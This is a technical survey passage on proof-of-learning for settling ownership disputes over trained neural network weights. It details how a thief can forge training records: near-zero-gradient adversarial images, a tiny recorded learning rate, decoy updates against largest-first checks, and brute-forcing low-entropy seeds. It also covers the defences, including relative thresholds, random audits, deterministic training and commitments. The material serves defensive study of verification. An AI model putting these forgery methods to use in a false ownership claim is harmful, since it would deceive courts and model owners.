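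Thudi and colleagues also proved that substitutes become easier to find as batches grow, if the two datasets come from the same source. The average gradients of two very large random batches are nearly the same, much as two large opinion polls of the same population give similar results.

They stress that this is not an attack on PoL, because the forger is the developer and already has the complete log. A thief with only the final weights has to invent the checkpoints too. *zkUnlearner* (2025) formally defines forgery as a search for a batch whose gradient nearly matches that of a known batch at known weights, and this thief has no known batches to match. The results are more relevant to an insider who copied the checkpoints but not the list of batches or all the data. The insider already has a valid path and could try to find data to fit it.

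Later research suggests that the substitutions are easier to detect than they first appeared. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors from forged batches with those from honest replays, using four models with up to 5.7 million weights. In ordinary 32-bit precision, an honest replay of one step on the same type of chip was off by no more than about a millionth. Replacing a whole batch gave an error at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. Replacing a single example sometimes gave an error close to the honest range, but at other points in training the error was nearly 100,000 times too large.

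With bfloat16, a less precise number format, replacing a whole batch gave errors only about 100 times those from honest training. Errors can also grow when the trainer and verifier use different chips. For the smallest image model tested, errors from honest training were around $10^{-8}$ on one chip but could reach $10^{-6}$ when the verifier used another. A verifier who measured errors only on its own chip might therefore reject an honest trainer.

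Suliman and colleagues describe a stricter proposal by Baluta and colleagues to accept no error at all. A replay can be exact if it uses the original seeds, software and hardware, and Baluta and colleagues proved that existing forging methods cannot produce an exact match. But an ownership dispute may arise years after the original machines are gone, so Suliman and colleagues prefer a small threshold based on measured errors. PoL thresholds can be far looser. The figure of about 0.7 for ResNet-20 is hundreds of thousands of times the single-step errors that Suliman and colleagues measured, though on other models. A verifier that tolerant might accept many of the forged batches that Suliman and colleagues could detect.

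Neither result shows that exact forgery is impossible. For simple, fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues reduced the search for a substitute batch to a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. Most would not be valid labelled images, because pixels must lie between 0 and 255 and each label must name one class. They conjecture that finding a usable solution may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models. Like Jia and colleagues' conjecture about inversion, this one has not been proved.

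*The Measure of Deception* (2025) suggests statistical tests that a verifier can also use to check whether the batches in a record look like random samples. These tests could expose a thief who picked unusual examples to reach the stolen weights, but a thief who knew the tests might choose batches that pass them.

### A secret that the weights do not reveal

Another approach avoids the assumption about how easy a false proof is to produce by having the trainer plant a secret in the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to do this for networks that meet certain conditions. The training algorithm produces a hidden input $\mathbf{z}$ along with the model. The model gives nearly the same output for $\mathbf{z}$ as for an input of all zeros, and a verifier can check this with two queries. According to the theorem, nobody else can find a passing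 input in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation, even with a full description of the model. The planted secret barely changes the statistical distribution of the trained models.

PoL lacks this kind of guarantee against a holder of the final weights. But this guarantee is narrower, because $\mathbf{z}$ is evidence of who holds the trainer's secret and contains no record of the training. The method cannot protect models that already exist, because the trainer must use the modified algorithm from the start. Anyone who learns $\mathbf{z}$ during a court case could also present it as their own in the next one, unless the trainer had registered a dated commitment to it.

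## Known thresholds and predictable checks

Nobody has found a way to make a valid training record that ends in stolen weights with little compute. A thief may not need a fully valid record, because a PoL verifier only checks that replaying certain intervals gives weights within the threshold $\delta$ of the recorded ones. A thief who knows $\delta$ can invent a record in which every step is false but the error stays below $\delta$. If the thief knows which intervals the verifier will choose, they need only make those genuine and can invent the rest.

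### Checkpoints closer together than the tolerance

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, published the first forgery to exploit the threshold. In the model with a single weight, suppose the thief has stolen the final weight, 2.741, chooses a start of 1, and knows that the verifier accepts errors of up to 0.1. Without doing any training, the thief writes down 20 equal moves from 1 to 2.741, each about 0.087 long.

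The thief now needs training data that leave the weight almost unchanged. At weight 1, an example with input 6 and correct output 6 works, because the model's answer is already right and the gradient is zero. The verifier loads weight 1, trains on this example, gets 1 again and compares it with the recorded 1.087. The difference is below 0.1, so the interval passes. The other 19 intervals pass in the same way, each with its own input. The recorded weight rises from 1 to 2.741 over the 20 intervals, although training does not move the weight in any replay.

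For an image classifier, the thief starts from real images and adjusts their pixels until the gradient is nearly zero. The technique comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer, but here the changes make the model more confident of the right answer. On CIFAR-10, ten rounds of adjustment reduced the loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared length of the gradient from 61 to 0.12. The altered images look the same as the originals.

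The forged run must also start from weights that look random, preferably ones not too far from the stolen weights. Zhang and colleagues draw random values, then arrange them in the same order of size as the stolen weights. The test of initial weights checks only which values occur, not where they are, so the arrangement does not affect the result.

Zhang and colleagues measure the work of forgery in gradient computations. Each forged step takes 31, with three in each of ten rounds of adjustment and one for the update itself. Honest training of ResNet-20 takes 78,000, so forgery takes less computation than training if the forged record has fewer than $78{,}000 / 31 \approx 2{,}516$ steps. A faster version adjusts the data for a whole checkpoint interval at once and needs 31 gradient computations per interval rather than per step. With an interval of 100 steps, this would in theory raise the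 limit to 251,600 steps. In practice, 100 batches did not fit in GPU memory at once, and the saving was much smaller.

The table gives the lengths of forged record that worked in their experiments, all with $k = 100$.

| Model and data | Steps in the honest run | Forged steps, basic version | Forged steps, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
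| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| ResNet-18, 10 classes of ImageNet | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

A shorter record leaves the gaps between checkpoints too wide, and a longer one takes more time to forge than the model took to train. Zhang and colleagues counted a forgery as successful only if its replay errors were smaller than an honest record's on all four distance measures. Any threshold loose enough to accept the honest record would therefore also accept a successful forgery. Replaying more intervals would not help the verifier, since all of them pass.

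The upper limits come from measured running times, which is why some exceed 2,516. They imply that one forged step on CIFAR-10 took about as long as 20 training steps. Fang and colleagues later estimated that each round of adjustment takes 43 forward passes (runs of the model on a batch). At that rate, a forged step would take about as long as 144 training steps, and the basic version could not have been faster than honest training on CIFAR-10 at all. Many batches may have needed fewer than ten rounds, but the two estimates are still hard to reconcile.

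Zhang and colleagues argue that a verifier can't defeat the forgery by demanding a minimum number of steps, because forged records can be about as long as honest ones. Their ImageNet result supports this, but on CIFAR-10 the longest successful forgery covers only about 15 epochs, compared with 200 for the honest run. An expert could reasonably ask whether anyone can train ResNet-20 to 90% accuracy that quickly. The expert could also measure the accuracy of the intermediate checkpoints, but Zhang and colleagues found that a thief can closely imitate the rise in accuracy of a real run by adding a lot of noise to the stolen weights for the early checkpoints and less for the later ones.

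The forgery worked in two further tests. In one, the trainer used half of CIFAR-10 and the thief altered images from the other half, so that comparing the two datasets would not reveal the alterations. In the other, the thief used a much slower graphics processor than the trainer and still finished sooner.

### The dispute over the checkpoint interval

Fang and colleagues' main objection was that the verifier sets $k$, and that a smaller $k$ with a smaller $\delta$ stopped the attack on CIFAR-100. They explain that a thief can make the gradient small but has trouble reducing it to zero, because deep-learning software adds small constants in some layers to avoid numerical problems. The loss therefore stays above zero even when the model's answer is perfect, and each step still moves the weights a little. A threshold suited to the noise from 100 steps of honest training is loose enough to hide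 this movement, but one suited to 10 steps may not be.

They also reproduced the forgery. On CIFAR-10 its errors stayed below the threshold they had chosen for their tests, 0.8% of the reference distance $d_{\text{ref}}$ between independently trained models. On CIFAR-100 the errors were roughly 6% to 10% of $d_{\text{ref}}$. These results are good evidence for their claim that the attack depends on the dataset and the settings.

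They are less convincing when they describe Zhang and colleagues' setting as a weakened form of PoL. Jia and colleagues had recommended one checkpoint per epoch as sufficient, which means $k = 390$, so an interval of 100 was stricter than the original advice. A trainer who followed that advice could not satisfy a verifier who later asked for $k = 10$. Using $k = 10$ also takes ten times the storage of $k = 100$, or 2.3 petabytes for a 300-gigabyte model trained for 78,000 steps.

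The amount of honest noise matters more than who chose the interval. With $k = 100$, Zhang and colleagues measured honest errors of up to 3.3% of the reference distance on CIFAR-10 and 33% on CIFAR-100, using straight-line distance. A threshold above 33% would let a thief get from a random start to the stolen weights in about three jumps. (Fang and colleagues give the CIFAR-100 threshold as 10%, which would have rejected those honest records, so the two accounts do not quite match.)

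The suspicion that Zhang and colleagues made and checked their proofs on the same machine is also unresolved. Their experiments with different processors compared how long forging and training took but did not test whether a record made on one type of processor passes when the verifier uses another.

### A record with a tiny learning rate

Fang and colleagues then exploited the threshold more simply with what they call the infinitesimal update attack. The thief again spaces the checkpoints evenly between a random start and the stolen weights, but records an extremely small learning rate instead of altering the data.

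In the one-weight example, the thief can keep the ordinary training example, with input 2 and correct output 6, and report a learning rate of 0.000001. Two replayed steps then move the weight from 1 to about 1.00003, which is within 0.1 of the recorded 1.087, so the interval passes. The data hardly matter, because such a small learning rate makes every update tiny. Fang and colleagues had noted in their earlier blog post that the verifier takes the settings from the prover and has no way to check them.

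The thief does no training. Spacing the checkpoints takes about one arithmetic operation per weight for each interval, which Fang and colleagues count as at most one forward pass. By that count, forging a ResNet-20 record with 780 intervals takes at most 780 forward passes. Honest training takes the equivalent of 234,000, at about three for each of its 78,000 steps. Fang and colleagues report that their attack is more than 40 times faster than the earlier forgery.

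In the tests, the verifier replayed every interval with an error threshold of 0.8% of the reference distance. The forged records passed on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with every error far below the threshold. Unlike the altered images, a tiny learning rate is certain to work against a fixed threshold, because the thief can always make the updates smaller.

Keeping $\delta$ secret would not help much, because a cautious thief can put the checkpoints closer together. A random start is about as far from the stolen weights as an unrelated trained model is. A forged record with 780 intervals, as many as the honest run has at $k = 100$, can therefore cover the distance in moves of about 0.13% of $d_{\text{ref}}$ each. Honest replays of a single training step are off by about 0.1%. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the forgery would leave almost no room for the noise of one honest step, let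 alone the 100 in each interval.

The same reasoning counts against the rule of thumb of setting $\delta$ to the average size of a few training updates. With a threshold that large, a verifier who replays single steps can't tell an ordinary update from no update.

### Reproducibility and the threshold nobody can compute

Both forgeries exploit a weakness in an assumption that Fang and colleagues call reproducibility. It holds that if the log contains the data and settings for each step, a verifier can reproduce every honest step to within some small error $\delta$. This is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect false steps to produce errors larger than $\delta$, which the verifier also needs.

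Ideally the verifier would use the tightest threshold that honest trainers can meet. Fang and colleagues prove that one exists, roughly as follows. Repeating a training step many times gives slightly different weights each time, which form a cloud around their average. If the noise is spread smoothly, the share of the cloud inside a sphere centered on that average rises from 0 to 100% without jumps as the sphere grows. It must therefore reach the required pass rate for honest steps, say 99%, at some radius. The smallest such radius is the best threshold for that step.

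Nobody knows enough about the noise to calculate this radius. The sphere is also centred on the average of all possible honest results, whereas a training record contains only one of them. And the best radius may differ from step to step. The original scheme used a single $\delta$ because it assumed the noise was similar at every step, but Zhang and colleagues found larger errors early in training than later.

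Measured tolerances may still be good enough in practice. *TAO* (2025) studies a similar problem in running trained models, where different chips also give slightly different results. In its experiments on an image classifier and two language models, an attacker tried to change a model's answer while keeping all numerical errors within the permitted limits. Limits based on measured errors stopped the attack in every setting, but limits derived from the theory of rounding errors left language models slightly vulnerable. A training replay is harder to check because errors from each step carry over into the next.

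Removing the noise would avoid the problem. Liu and Sharma's system is designed to let a verifier replay each step exactly, which leaves no tolerance for a thief to exploit. The approach requires the trainer to use the system from the start of the run.

### Decoys for the largest-first check

Fang and colleagues' second forgery, which they call the blindfold top-$Q$ attack, exploits how the verifier chooses which updates to check. The thief knows that the verifier will replay the $Q$ largest updates in each epoch, and so begins each epoch with $Q$ intervals of genuine training at a very high learning rate. The verifier picks these large updates, which pass because the training was real. The thief fills the rest of the epoch with small invented updates that lead towards the stolen weights.

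The thief has to perform only the training steps that the verifier will replay, which are $Qk$ of the $S$ steps in each epoch. Any reduction in the verifier's computation therefore reduces the thief's by the same proportion. With $k = 1$ and $Q = 5$, the thief performs 5 of every 390 steps, or 1.3% of the training. With $k = 100$ and $Q = 3$, the thief performs 77% of the training, so the attack saves little computation.

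Fang and colleagues estimate that each update takes $3kQ/s + 1$ forward passes on average, where $s$ is the number of steps per epoch. This formula treats every step as a separate interval, so it is correct only for $k = 1$. With $Q = 5$ it gives 1.04 forward passes, compared with 3 for an honest step. One of those 1.04 passes is for spacing the checkpoints, and they describe that figure as an upper limit.

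They tested the attack with $Q = 5$ on both CIFAR datasets. The verifier selected false updates only when it replayed more than the five largest updates per epoch. Jia and colleagues had considered replaying one per epoch sufficient against the forgery they tested.

Jia and colleagues had already warned in their original article that a thief who knows $Q$, or faces a small $Q$, could make $Q$ legitimate updates with an arbitrarily large learning rate. They suggested using a larger $Q$, adding random checks, or periodically testing the model's accuracy, which such large updates would probably lower. Their main procedure did not include any of these defenses.

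Representativeness is the assumption that at least one of the updates checked in a false record will be invalid, and it fails here. Fang and colleagues argue that a selection rule can guarantee representativeness only if it accounts for how updates relate to one another, because the validity of the checked updates has to be evidence about the rest. Which updates in a training run provide such evidence is an open question in optimization.

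PoL's design makes the question especially difficult. The verifier starts every replay from a recorded checkpoint, so an interval can be valid even if the thief invented its starting checkpoint, as with the decoys. A thief who can apply the selection rule in advance can also keep revising a record until the selection includes none of the false intervals.

### How many false intervals random checks find

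A random choice of intervals removes this advantage, provided the thief cannot predict it. How well it works depends on how much of the record is false. *BioZero* (2024), which concerns the checking of fingerprints and other biometric data, gives the general formula. If $w$ of $N$ entries are false and the verifier checks $t$ different entries at random, the probability of missing all the false ones is

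$$P_{\text{miss}} = \frac{N-w}{N} \times \frac{N-w-1}{N-1} \times \cdots \times \frac{N-w-t+1}{N-t+1}$$

Each fraction is the chance that one more check lands on an honest entry, given that all the earlier checks did.

The following example is a calculation, not a published experiment. It applies the formula to a verifier who replays 20 intervals from a record of 780, the number in the ResNet-20 run at $k = 100$. It assumes that a false interval always fails when replayed.

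| False intervals out of 780 | Chance that 20 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 19% |
| 39 | 65% |
| 78 | 88% |
| 390 | More than 99.9999% |

A record in which half the intervals are false passes the check less than once in a million attempts, but a record with a single false interval nearly always passes. To catch that interval 95% of the time, the verifier would have to replay 741 of the 780 intervals.

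A verifier who replays the 20 largest updates is certain to catch a single jump to the stolen weights, but will miss 760 false intervals if the record also contains 20 genuine ones with larger updates. *BioZero* notes that a cheat who can predict which entries will be checked is certain to pass by falsifying only the others.

Some checking schemes aim only to make cheating unprofitable. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the prover posts hashes of the weights before learning which stages of training the verifier will check. The number of stages checked then needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of stages in the run. This is useful when the prover is a contractor who loses payment if caught. A thief may risk little by making a false ownership claim that could bring a large gain, so a court would want the chance of accepting a false claim to be small.

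### What each remedy can stop

A smaller checkpoint interval makes the altered-image forgery harder, as the CIFAR-100 experiments showed, but does little against a forgery that uses a tiny learning rate. A record with $k = 10$ has ten times as many checkpoints as one with $k = 100$, so the thief can cover the same distance in moves a tenth as long. A smaller interval also reduces the computation needed for decoys unless the verifier raises $Q$, because each genuine interval contains fewer training steps.

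Zhang and colleagues considered thresholds that change during training. Errors in honest records shrink as the model converges, while errors in their forged records stayed about the same, so a verifier could use a loose threshold early in the run and a tight one later. But they pointed out that the thief can put the later checkpoints closer together. A schedule of thresholds known in advance therefore has the same weakness as a single known threshold.

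Thresholds based on the particular computation may do better. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tested this on AI workflows whose results vary from run to run. With the same five repetitions of each run, replacing a constant threshold with one set for each execution raised the number of attacks detected from 2 of 29 to 19 of 29, without rejecting any honest result. The best constant threshold that also rejected no honest result detected only 9, even when chosen with hindsight. The results suggest that a verifier can gain more from a better threshold than from more measurements, although the workflows tested were not training runs.

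Fang and colleagues propose a threshold that depends on the size of the update being checked. Let $g$ be the recorded change in the weights over an interval and $g'$ the change in the verifier's replay. The interval passes only if

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \cdot \min\big(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a number the verifier chooses. In the one-weight forgery with the tiny learning rate, the recorded change is 0.087 and the replayed change 0.00003. With $\alpha = 1$, the permitted error is only 0.00003, so the interval fails by a wide margin. Shrinking the updates no longer helps the thief, because the tolerance shrinks with them.

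The rule also checks direction. Noise should not reverse an update, since a step in the opposite direction would make the model worse. Fang and colleagues proved that for any permitted angle between $g$ and $g'$ there is a value of $\alpha$ that enforces it. For $\alpha = 1$ the angle must be less than 60 degrees, because the difference between the two updates is then the shortest side of the triangle they form. In a space with 270,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so they would fail this test.

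With $\alpha = 1$, the rule rejected the altered-image forgery and the forgery that used a tiny learning rate on both datasets. Fang and colleagues also trained a model with a learning rate 100 times lower than usual to test whether the rule would reject honest trainers whose updates are small. The rule accepted the model in all five runs.

This is the most promising repair of the threshold, but it was tested only against forgeries designed to beat a fixed $\delta$. A thief who knows the new rule would look for training data or settings whose updates roughly match the invented ones in both length and direction. This resembles steering a run towards known weights, which nobody who has tried has managed, though the thief now has some room for error. In their earlier version, Fang and colleagues list as an open question whether an adversary who knows how the verifier calculates its thresholds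 could bypass even the best verifier. Honest trainers may also have trouble passing when the verifier uses different hardware or a long interval, because noise can then be large compared with the update.

The verifier needs both a better threshold, so that false intervals fail when replayed, and random checks, so that any interval might be replayed. It should also keep checking the largest updates, because random checks are unlikely to find a single jump.

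A fixed list of permitted settings would limit the thief further. Jia and colleagues already require training algorithms to come from an accepted list, which could also give a range of learning rates for each kind of model, with a minimum that rules out the tiny learning rate. But many honest runs start with a very low rate and raise it gradually, or lower it almost to zero at the end, so the list would have to specify whole learning-rate schedules. A thief could still go back to altered images with ordinary settings, but that takes far more computation and does not work reliably at small intervals. Requiring provers to commit to their data early would also make that attack harder.

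A maximum learning rate limits the size of the decoys. Suppose the permitted settings never produce an update longer than 1 unit on ResNet-20, where a random start is about 70 units from the stolen weights. The thief can't hide a longer false update among the genuine ones, and ordinary training does not bring the record closer to the stolen weights. The record must then contain at least 70 false intervals. If it has 780 intervals in all, 20 random checks would miss every false one about 15% of the time, and 60 checks about 0.3% of the time. At $k = 100$, those 60 checks take 6,000 training steps, or 8% of the original run. The calculation assumes that every false interval fails its replay, which nobody has tested against a thief who knows the improved threshold.

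In PoLO, Deng and colleagues replace replay with a chain of watermarks. The forgeries described here do not apply to it, because it has no distance threshold to stay under and no training steps for the verifier to repeat. Deng and colleagues present this as a consequence of the design, not as an experimental result.

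## Secret randomness in training and in the audit

A thief may be unable to predict the verifier's random choice of intervals. Training also involves randomness, from seeds and hardware noise, and Jia and colleagues assume that the thief knows neither.

| Randomness | Who knows it, and when | What depends on the thief not knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds for the initial weights, batch order and similar draws | The trainer, before the run; later the verifier and anyone who copies the code or logs | Whether the thief can repeat the same run |
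| Hardware noise | Nobody in advance; afterwards, anyone with the checkpoints can see its effects | Whether repeating the run gives the same weights |
| Audit randomness | Nobody until the draw, then everyone involved | Whether the thief can put false intervals where nobody will look |

Seeds are hard to keep secret. Developers usually write them into the training code or its configuration files, where an employee can copy them. A verifier also needs them to replay the run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer shares its random draws with the auditor. In OVIG, the seeds and data order are public before training starts.

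### Why a noisy run is hard to copy

Jia and colleagues model a training step as the ordinary update plus noise:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}_t + z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the error from the hardware and low-level software at step $t$. They assume that the noise at each step is independent of the noise at other steps and follows the same distribution. They also hold the batches fixed, so someone who knows $W_t$ can predict everything about $W_{t+1}$ except $z_t$. Each step therefore adds the same amount of entropy, and for a run from known initial weights

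$$H(W_1, \dots, W_T \mid W_0) = T \cdot H(z_0)$$

By their Theorem 1, the entropy of training grows linearly with the number of steps. If the noise added just one bit of entropy per step, the 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run would allow $2^{78{,}000}$ equally likely paths, which is why they dismiss exact copying.

Jia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by repeating a run with the same initial weights and batches. The table gives the largest Euclidean error as a share of $d_{\text{ref}}$, the distance between independently trained models.

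| How they repeated the run | Normalised error |
|---|---|
| The whole run, without restarting | 0.955 |
| One step at a time, each from a recorded checkpoint | 0.001 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 |

Deterministic operations, a software setting meant to make computation repeatable, cut the error by about 40%, but did not reduce it for ResNet-50. They also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

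Runs of a deep network end up with very different final weights because training amplifies small differences, an effect the theorem does not cover. In the one-weight model, by contrast, each step multiplies any earlier error by 0.6. If the noise never exceeds 0.001 per step, the weight stays within 0.0025 of its noise-free value however long the run lasts, even though the entropy of the path keeps growing.

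Theorem 1 concerns copying one particular record, so Jia and colleagues' conclusion that only the trainer can claim the exact model does not follow from it. A verifier accepts any record that ends in the disputed weights and passes the checks. The forgery with the tiny learning rate passed even though it shared only the final weights with the trainer's record. The theorem also does not rule out a fully valid record that follows a different path.

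### Removing the noise

Much of the noise comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of processor split them differently.

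*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic program gives the same result every time on the same machine, while a reproducible one gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results from repeated runs on one type of graphics processor, but the weights diverged across three types, even with the same seed, software version and deterministic settings.

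Their finding is hard to reconcile with the error of 0.569 that Jia and colleagues measured with deterministic operations. The earlier experiment may have left some source of randomness uncontrolled, or used more than one type of chip. The discrepancy matters because a thief may be able to rent the same type of chip the trainer used, and if training on it is deterministic, $H(z_0)$ is zero and Theorem 1 gives no protection.

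Jia and colleagues suggest that counter-based random number generators could remove most or all of the noise. Such a generator computes each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every machine gets the same numbers. It doesn't control the order of additions, which needs a separate remedy.

Srivastava and colleagues' remedy is to train in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer's computation. Rounding removes most differences between processors, but two processors sometimes compute values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, except where the value was so close to the rounded result that another processor would round it the same way, and the auditor follows the log. In their tests, the auditor reproduced the trainer's weights exactly for ResNet-50 and for a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language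 model. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer cannot tell in advance which ones the auditor will need. For ResNet-50, the compressed log took at least 91 megabytes per step, about as much as saving all 23 million weights. At that rate, the 100-epoch run would produce about 7 terabytes.

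A dishonest trainer could choose some rounding directions to influence the final model. If the auditor follows the log only near rounding boundaries, the trainer has 25 yes-or-no choices per step, or about 2 million over the run, while the final weights contain about 736 million bits. A thief with a fixed seed and dataset would therefore have almost no chance of reaching someone else's weights this way.

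In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) fix the order of the additions instead. Their software library, RepOps, computes the entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds the terms of each entry in a set order. RepOps made training a Llama model with about a billion weights take 67% longer on one processor and 374% longer on an older, smaller one. The researchers object to the rounding log because nothing guarantees that differences between processors stay within the extra digits. They also want a method that suits the low-precision formats common in large models, although the version of RepOps they tested supported only 32-bit numbers and a single processor.

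Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to a cluster and used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Any step of the run gives the same bits on Nvidia and Apple graphics chips and on ordinary processors. The order of the data depends only on the seed and the dataset, not on the number of machines. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so anyone can replay a step on one device and compare its hash with the published one.

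On six machines with eight graphics processors each, training without hashing was about five times slower than with optimised standard software. Hashing every step, as the released run did, raises the slowdown to about 6.7 times. Partly because of the slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues trained their model on about a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and their model does worse on benchmarks. Few commercial developers would accept such a slowdown just to prepare for a possible ownership dispute.

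In return, they would get an exact comparison, with a threshold $\delta$ of zero. A record with a tiny learning rate or altered images then fails in any false interval that the verifier replays, because the training steps do not produce exactly the invented checkpoint. A hash is also enough for the comparison, so the prover can delete most checkpoints and regenerate them when needed.

### A thief who knows the seed, the data and the code

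Suppose a former employee has the training code, data and seed, and later steals the final weights, but never had the checkpoints. On ordinary hardware, the seed helps very little. The thief can repeat the run with the right initial weights and batches, but for ResNet-20 the result would be about 68 units from the stolen weights, compared with about 71 for a run with different seeds. The difference is probably not chance, since Fang and colleagues found that distances between independent runs varied by only about 0.2 units, but the thief still has no record that ends in the stolen weights.

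If training is bitwise reproducible, the thief can get every checkpoint exactly by rerunning it. The rerun takes all 78,000 steps, so the forgery needs as much computation as honest training, and an accepted record still shows that somebody did the work. But the thief's record is identical to the trainer's, so the court has to decide by precedence, as it would with a stolen record.

The dispute procedure in *Verde* has the same limit. It applies when two parties were supposed to run the same training program but got different results. A referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step where they disagree, then the first operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. If the parties save 20 checkpoints at each stage of the search, they rerun less than 6% of the training. The referee finds the correct result as long as one party is honest. But if the thief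 has regenerated the trainer's record, all the hashes match, so there is no disagreement for the referee to resolve.

Open-1B is an extreme case, because anyone can download or regenerate a valid record of its training. This makes it easy to check how the model was trained. But the record cannot show who trained it, so that evidence has to come from the date and name on the publication.

Keeping the seed secret still gives some protection when training is reproducible. The run is then completely determined by the seed, data and code. For a thief who knows the data and code, its entropy cannot exceed that of the seed:

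$$H(W_0, \dots, W_T) \le H(\text{seed})$$

A random 32-bit seed has 32 bits of entropy whether the run lasts 100 steps or 100,000. Developers often pick memorable seeds such as 0 or 42, which have much less entropy.

A thief who has only the final weights may need a full training run to test each guess at the random seed. But if the trainer published a dated hash of the initial weights, the thief can test a seed by generating the initial weights from it and hashing them. At a thousand guesses per second, trying all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds would take about 50 days. The thief would then need only one full run to regenerate the training record. A trainer who publishes hashes from the start should use a much longer random seed or include a secret random number in each hash.

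### Committing before the draw

Even with exact replay, the prover has to fix the whole record before anyone draws the checks, or a thief could train only the selected intervals:

1. The prover publishes a commitment to every checkpoint, batch list and setting.
2. Somebody draws the intervals at random.
3. The prover reveals the checkpoints and data for those intervals, with evidence that they belong to the commitment.
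4. The verifier replays the intervals.

The commitment can be a single hash. In a Merkle tree, the prover hashes each checkpoint, then hashes the results together in pairs until one hash remains. The prover can later use a short list of intermediate hashes to show that a revealed checkpoint was among the originals.

Each interval after the first must also start from the committed checkpoint where the previous one ended, as OVIG requires. Otherwise a thief could submit hundreds of genuine but unconnected training intervals, and all of them would pass.

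A second audit ordered by a court needs a new draw from the same commitment. The scheme by Nguyen and colleagues that deletes unselected checkpoints would prevent this unless the prover could regenerate them exactly.

### What repeated tries cost

A thief who fails might change the record slightly, commit to the new version and hope for a luckier draw. Suppose each try passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, and failure has no consequences. The thief then needs $1/p$ tries on average and, when $p$ is small, has about a 63% chance of succeeding within that many.

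If half of a record's 780 intervals are false and the verifier replays 20, the record passes about 7 times in 10 million, so the thief needs about 1.3 million tries on average. With 60 replays, the average rises to about $10^{19}$.

Let $F$ be the cost of preparing the forged record and $c$ the cost of each try. The expected total is $F + c/p$. For forgery to cost at least as much as honest training, $C_T$, the cost per try must satisfy

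$$c \ge p\,(C_T - F)$$

In the example with 20 checks, the genuine half of the record takes about half the training computation, so $F$ is about $C_T/2$. Each try then has to take at least 3% of the computation of one training step. Changing a line in the log and recomputing a few hashes takes far less.

A court also has to consider what the thief would gain by winning, $G$, because another try is profitable whenever its cost $c$ is less than $pG$. For a model worth \$10 million, a fee of about \$7 per try would deter the thief with the half-false record. But a record with only 78 false intervals passes 20 checks about 12% of the time, so the fee would have to exceed \$1.2 million. With 60 checks, the same record passes about 0.14% of the time and a fee of \$14,000 is enough, so adding checks is better than charging a fee that honest trainers could not afford.

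A penalty for failed claims would fall mainly on forgers, but honest trainers also fail sometimes. Su and colleagues include this risk in their rule for setting a contractor's deposit. The rule works only if the audit is more likely to reject a cheat than to reject an honest contractor.

### Who makes the draw

The simplest arrangement is for the court's expert to draw the intervals after both parties have filed their commitments. Each new try then requires a new filing, which the court can refuse or charge for. But a corrupt expert could tell the thief the selection in advance, or choose intervals known to be genuine. To reduce this risk, the expert and both parties could each commit to a secret random number, reveal the numbers after the filings and combine them. The result is unpredictable if at least one participant is honest and nobody can withdraw after seeing the other numbers.

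With a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers at set times, the parties don't have to trust the expert's draw. The court names a future time, the parties commit to their records before then, and anyone can later check that the expert used the published number. The parties still have to trust the beacon's operator and the dates of the commitments. The court must also allow only one commitment per claim, because otherwise a thief could register many versions of a forged record before the draw and submit only one that passes the audit with the published number.

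In a hash-derived challenge, the verifier hashes the prover's commitment and uses the result to select which intervals to check, so nobody has to wait for a draw or trust the person making it. But the thief can do the same calculation in private. If the selection includes a false interval, the thief can change an unimportant detail, compute a new commitment and try again. An ordinary computer could make the 1.3 million tries in the example within minutes, and the court would see only the one that passed. A purely hash-derived challenge therefore needs enough checks to make $p$ extremely small.

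OVIG combines the commitment with a number that becomes public only later:

$$\rho_{\text{audit}} = H(\text{model commitment},\ \text{checkpoint commitment},\ \rho_{\text{post}})$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, not entropy, and $\rho_{\text{post}}$ comes from a beacon or a later blockchain block. The thief cannot compute the selection before committing, so trying commitments in private does not help.

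In an ownership dispute, the trainer can commit during the training run and leave the draw until the trial, which can be years later. If the court considers only commitments that predate the dispute, a thief cannot add new ones after seeing the draw. The thief then gets only one try for each forged record registered beforehand, and the registry can charge for each registration.

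## The training data: what the thief has and what the verifier sees

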